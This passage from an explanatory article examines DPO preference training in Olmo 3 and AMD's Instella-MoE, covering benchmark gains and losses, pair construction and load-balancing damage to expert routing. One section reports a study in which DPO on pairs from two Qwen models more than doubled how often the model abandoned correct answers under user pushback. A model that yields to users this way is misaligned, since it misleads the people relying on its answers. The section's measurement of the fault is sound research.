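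That conclusion is a little strong, because 32 attempts are too few to show everything a model can solve. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Raising the rate to 5% lifts that chance to 81%, even though the model could already solve the problem. The two competitions also contain only 60 problems in total. The curves do rule out that DPO only improved results on problems the model could already solve on most attempts.

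These results also suggest why DPO prepares a model well for RLVR. The model learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong, and a higher pass@k makes this less common on hard problems.

### Which pairs helped, and when to stop

For Instruct, the team could draw on a larger pool of models, and its first attempt at better data failed. It updated the older recipe with a newer judge and stronger models. The new pairs scored no higher than the data for OLMo 2, the previous generation. The averages below cover nine benchmarks, for a development version of the 7B model:

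| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| New judge and stronger models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Only pairs from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen pairs together | 60.4 |

The team's explanation is that nearly all the stronger models wrote good answers, so the two answers in a pair barely differed. Deliberately making the rejected answers worse recovered two points. This agrees with Geng, Ivison and colleagues, who found that pairs of excellent answers could even harm a student model.

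Combining both kinds of pairs gave the best average score, and Ettinger and colleagues call the strengths of the two kinds complementary. But more than two thirds of the advantage over Qwen pairs alone comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, which rose from 49.5 to 66.9. Three of the other eight scores fell slightly. The case for mixing would be stronger if the gain were spread more widely.

As the team increased the number of Qwen pairs, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell. AIME 2024 scores were still improving when the other two began to decline, so the team tuned dataset size as it would the learning rate. The effect of the prompt mixture was also hard to predict. Adding more coding prompts lowered the coding scores, and the team chose a mixture by trying nine.

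The chosen answers were often much longer than the rejected ones, by more than 500 tokens in a fifth of the pairs, and DPO on this data made the model wordy. The team therefore limited the gap to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs, deliberately accepting lower scores in mathematics, where longer answers help. Team members who tried the models nearly always preferred the one that gave shorter answers. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model that gave shorter answers also performed better. The team suspects that concise answers make better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed during that stage.

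Developers also used informal trials to choose which checkpoints went on to the next stage. These trials can catch faults that benchmarks miss, such as models introducing themselves as ChatGPT or Qwen, which Geng and Lambert list among the problems with the data. The published DPO scores are therefore for a model chosen partly by subjective judgment, which outsiders can't reproduce.

### Losses beside the gains

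The scores of the released Olmo 3 models include clear losses. "Final" below means after reinforcement learning, and the 32B Instruct model belongs to the later 3.1 release:

| Model and measure | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think, LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| 7B Think, MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| 7B Think, IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| 32B Think, AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
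| 32B Think, IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| 32B Instruct, AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| 32B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 32B Instruct, safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

In the reasoning models, DPO made instruction following worse, and reinforcement learning with an instruction checker then more than reversed the decline. The decline doesn't fit a simple reading of the delta learning hypothesis. Qwen 3 32B scored 25 points higher on IFEval than Qwen 3 0.6B, and more than 20,000 of the prompts contained precise instructions, so preference pairs built from their responses should have favoured instruction following. A gap between two models on some ability evidently doesn't guarantee that DPO will improve that ability.

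The safety score of the 32B Instruct model fell by 3.2 points after DPO and mostly stayed down, although the 7B Instruct model and both Think models scored slightly higher. The drop shows that a developer has to test safety again after DPO, even when the training prompts include thousands of unsafe requests, as these did.

The Instruct models gained far more from DPO than the Think models. They had more room to improve because they scored much lower after SFT, and part of the gain may come from recovering skills the model already had. The team built Instruct on the Think SFT checkpoint and then trained it to answer without long reasoning. At 7 billion parameters, the Think SFT model scored 57.6 on AIME 2025 and the Instruct SFT model scored 7.2. Preference pairs that favour fuller answers could restore some of that ability without teaching the model any new mathematics.

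### Sycophantic agreement from neutral-looking pairs

None of those benchmarks would catch a model that abandons a correct answer when a user objects. In August 2026, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured this at each stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. They then challenged the answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one:

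| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.5% |
| Released DPO checkpoint | 31.6% |
| Released final model | 33.0% |
| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs alone | 21.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs alone | 38.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs with the order reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |

The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage, and reinforcement learning did not bring it back down. The pairs from two fixed models caused most of the harm. Imitating the chosen answers produced less than half of the increase.

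The two Qwen models help explain this. Qwen 3 32B gave way in 13.6% of cases and Qwen 3 0.6B in 0.6%. The student trained on their pairs gave way nearly three times as often as Qwen 3 32B. DPO had extended the difference between the teachers, much as training on a preference for three bold headings over two had produced 81. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on pairs from different teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

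Almost nothing in the data resembles the fault. Only 4% of the pairs are conversations with several turns, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 conversations among roughly 260,000 pairs. Chosen and rejected answers agree with the user about equally often. When exactly one answer endorses a false belief, it is the chosen one in 10.6% of cases, so the labels discourage open flattery. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method flagged as most suspicious did not help. Training on fewer pairs lowered the fault's rate, from 31.1% with 75,000 random Qwen pairs to 14.3% with 10,000, but how well the model learned the preferences fell along a similar curve.

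Six related losses, including IPO, raised the rate at least as much on the same data, so DPO itself is not the whole cause. In Tülu 3, whose answers came from a large pool of models, the DPO stage lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues had likewise found that a single pair of models leaves a signature in the data, and this is a harmful example. A developer who uses such pairs should compare how often the two source models show faults the student might pick up, as well as their benchmark scores.

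The size of the effect depends on the test. Six further challenges named a particular wrong answer, such as "No, the answer is B". The SFT model gave in to these 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%, so DPO made no practical difference to a rate that was already near its maximum. The questions were also easy, and the model could reply only with a letter. Several of the 11 challenges are orders, so some of the increase may come from a stronger tendency to follow instructions. The students all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the test on the 32B model.

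### Instella-MoE: when DPO disturbs the routing

AMD reused the Olmo 3 Think pairs to train a different kind of network, the mixture-of-experts model Instella-MoE, which it released in September 2026. Most of its layers contain 64 small sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to six of them, so only 2.8 billion of the model's 16 billion parameters are active for each token.

The first DPO run converged normally, yet the mixture-of-experts model scored lower than the SFT checkpoint it started from. The same recipe had not caused this in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to load balancing, which keeps the router from overusing a few experts. This mechanism adds a bias to each expert's score and adjusts it after every step to shift tokens from busy experts to idle ones. A small extra term in the loss also penalizes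 uneven use.

This works in pretraining, when the weights change quickly. In DPO the learning rate was 5,000 times lower than at the peak of pretraining, but the bias still moved by 0.001 per step. Over the roughly 440 steps of the DPO stage, an expert's bias could shift by as much as 0.44 while the weights hardly changed. Tokens then went to experts that had not learned to handle them.

The team compared two runs that differed only in whether load balancing was on. With it on, the top-ranked expert changed for 54% of tokens relative to the SFT model. The overlap between the old and new sets of six experts was 0.42, so on average about three and a half of the six stayed the same. With it off, the top expert changed for 5% of tokens and the overlap was 0.94. The run with load balancing could still look normal because the DPO loss does not measure damage to answers outside the training pairs.

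With load balancing off, DPO improved the model, and the last stages added a little more:

| Instella-MoE | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve benchmarks | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.7 | 53.4 | 54.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 40.9 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| IFEval | 81.5 | 77.1 | 83.7 |

Liu and colleagues don't give a score for the failed run, so the amount of damage is unknown. Instruction following fell, as it had in both Olmo 3 reasoning models, so the shared recipe is a more likely cause than chance.

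To repair that loss, the team applied reinforcement learning on instruction following alone, which raised IFEval to 84.1 but cut AIME 2025 from 73.2 to 65.2. The team then trained the DPO model on its own answers with two teachers. The instruction specialist scored each token of answers to instruction-following prompts, and a frozen copy of the DPO model scored answers to all other prompts. This kept most of the instruction-following gain and restored mathematics performance.

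Liu and colleagues also ran their own tests on the Olmo 3 7B Think checkpoints and found a smaller benefit from DPO than the Olmo team did. Their average was 69.3 after SFT, 69.8 after DPO and 72.0 for the final model. Part of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks, but on the nine that both teams' averages include, DPO still adds 2.5 points in the Olmo team's measurements and only 0.6 in Liu and colleagues'. Some scores move in opposite directions. MATH rises from 94.7 to 95.5 in Liu and colleagues' tests but falls by two points in the Olmo team's, while AlpacaEval 2 falls from 46.7 to 45.2 in the former and rises by almost seven points in the latter. Both teams found better coding and worse instruction following after DPO, so those two effects are the safest to expect from this recipe.
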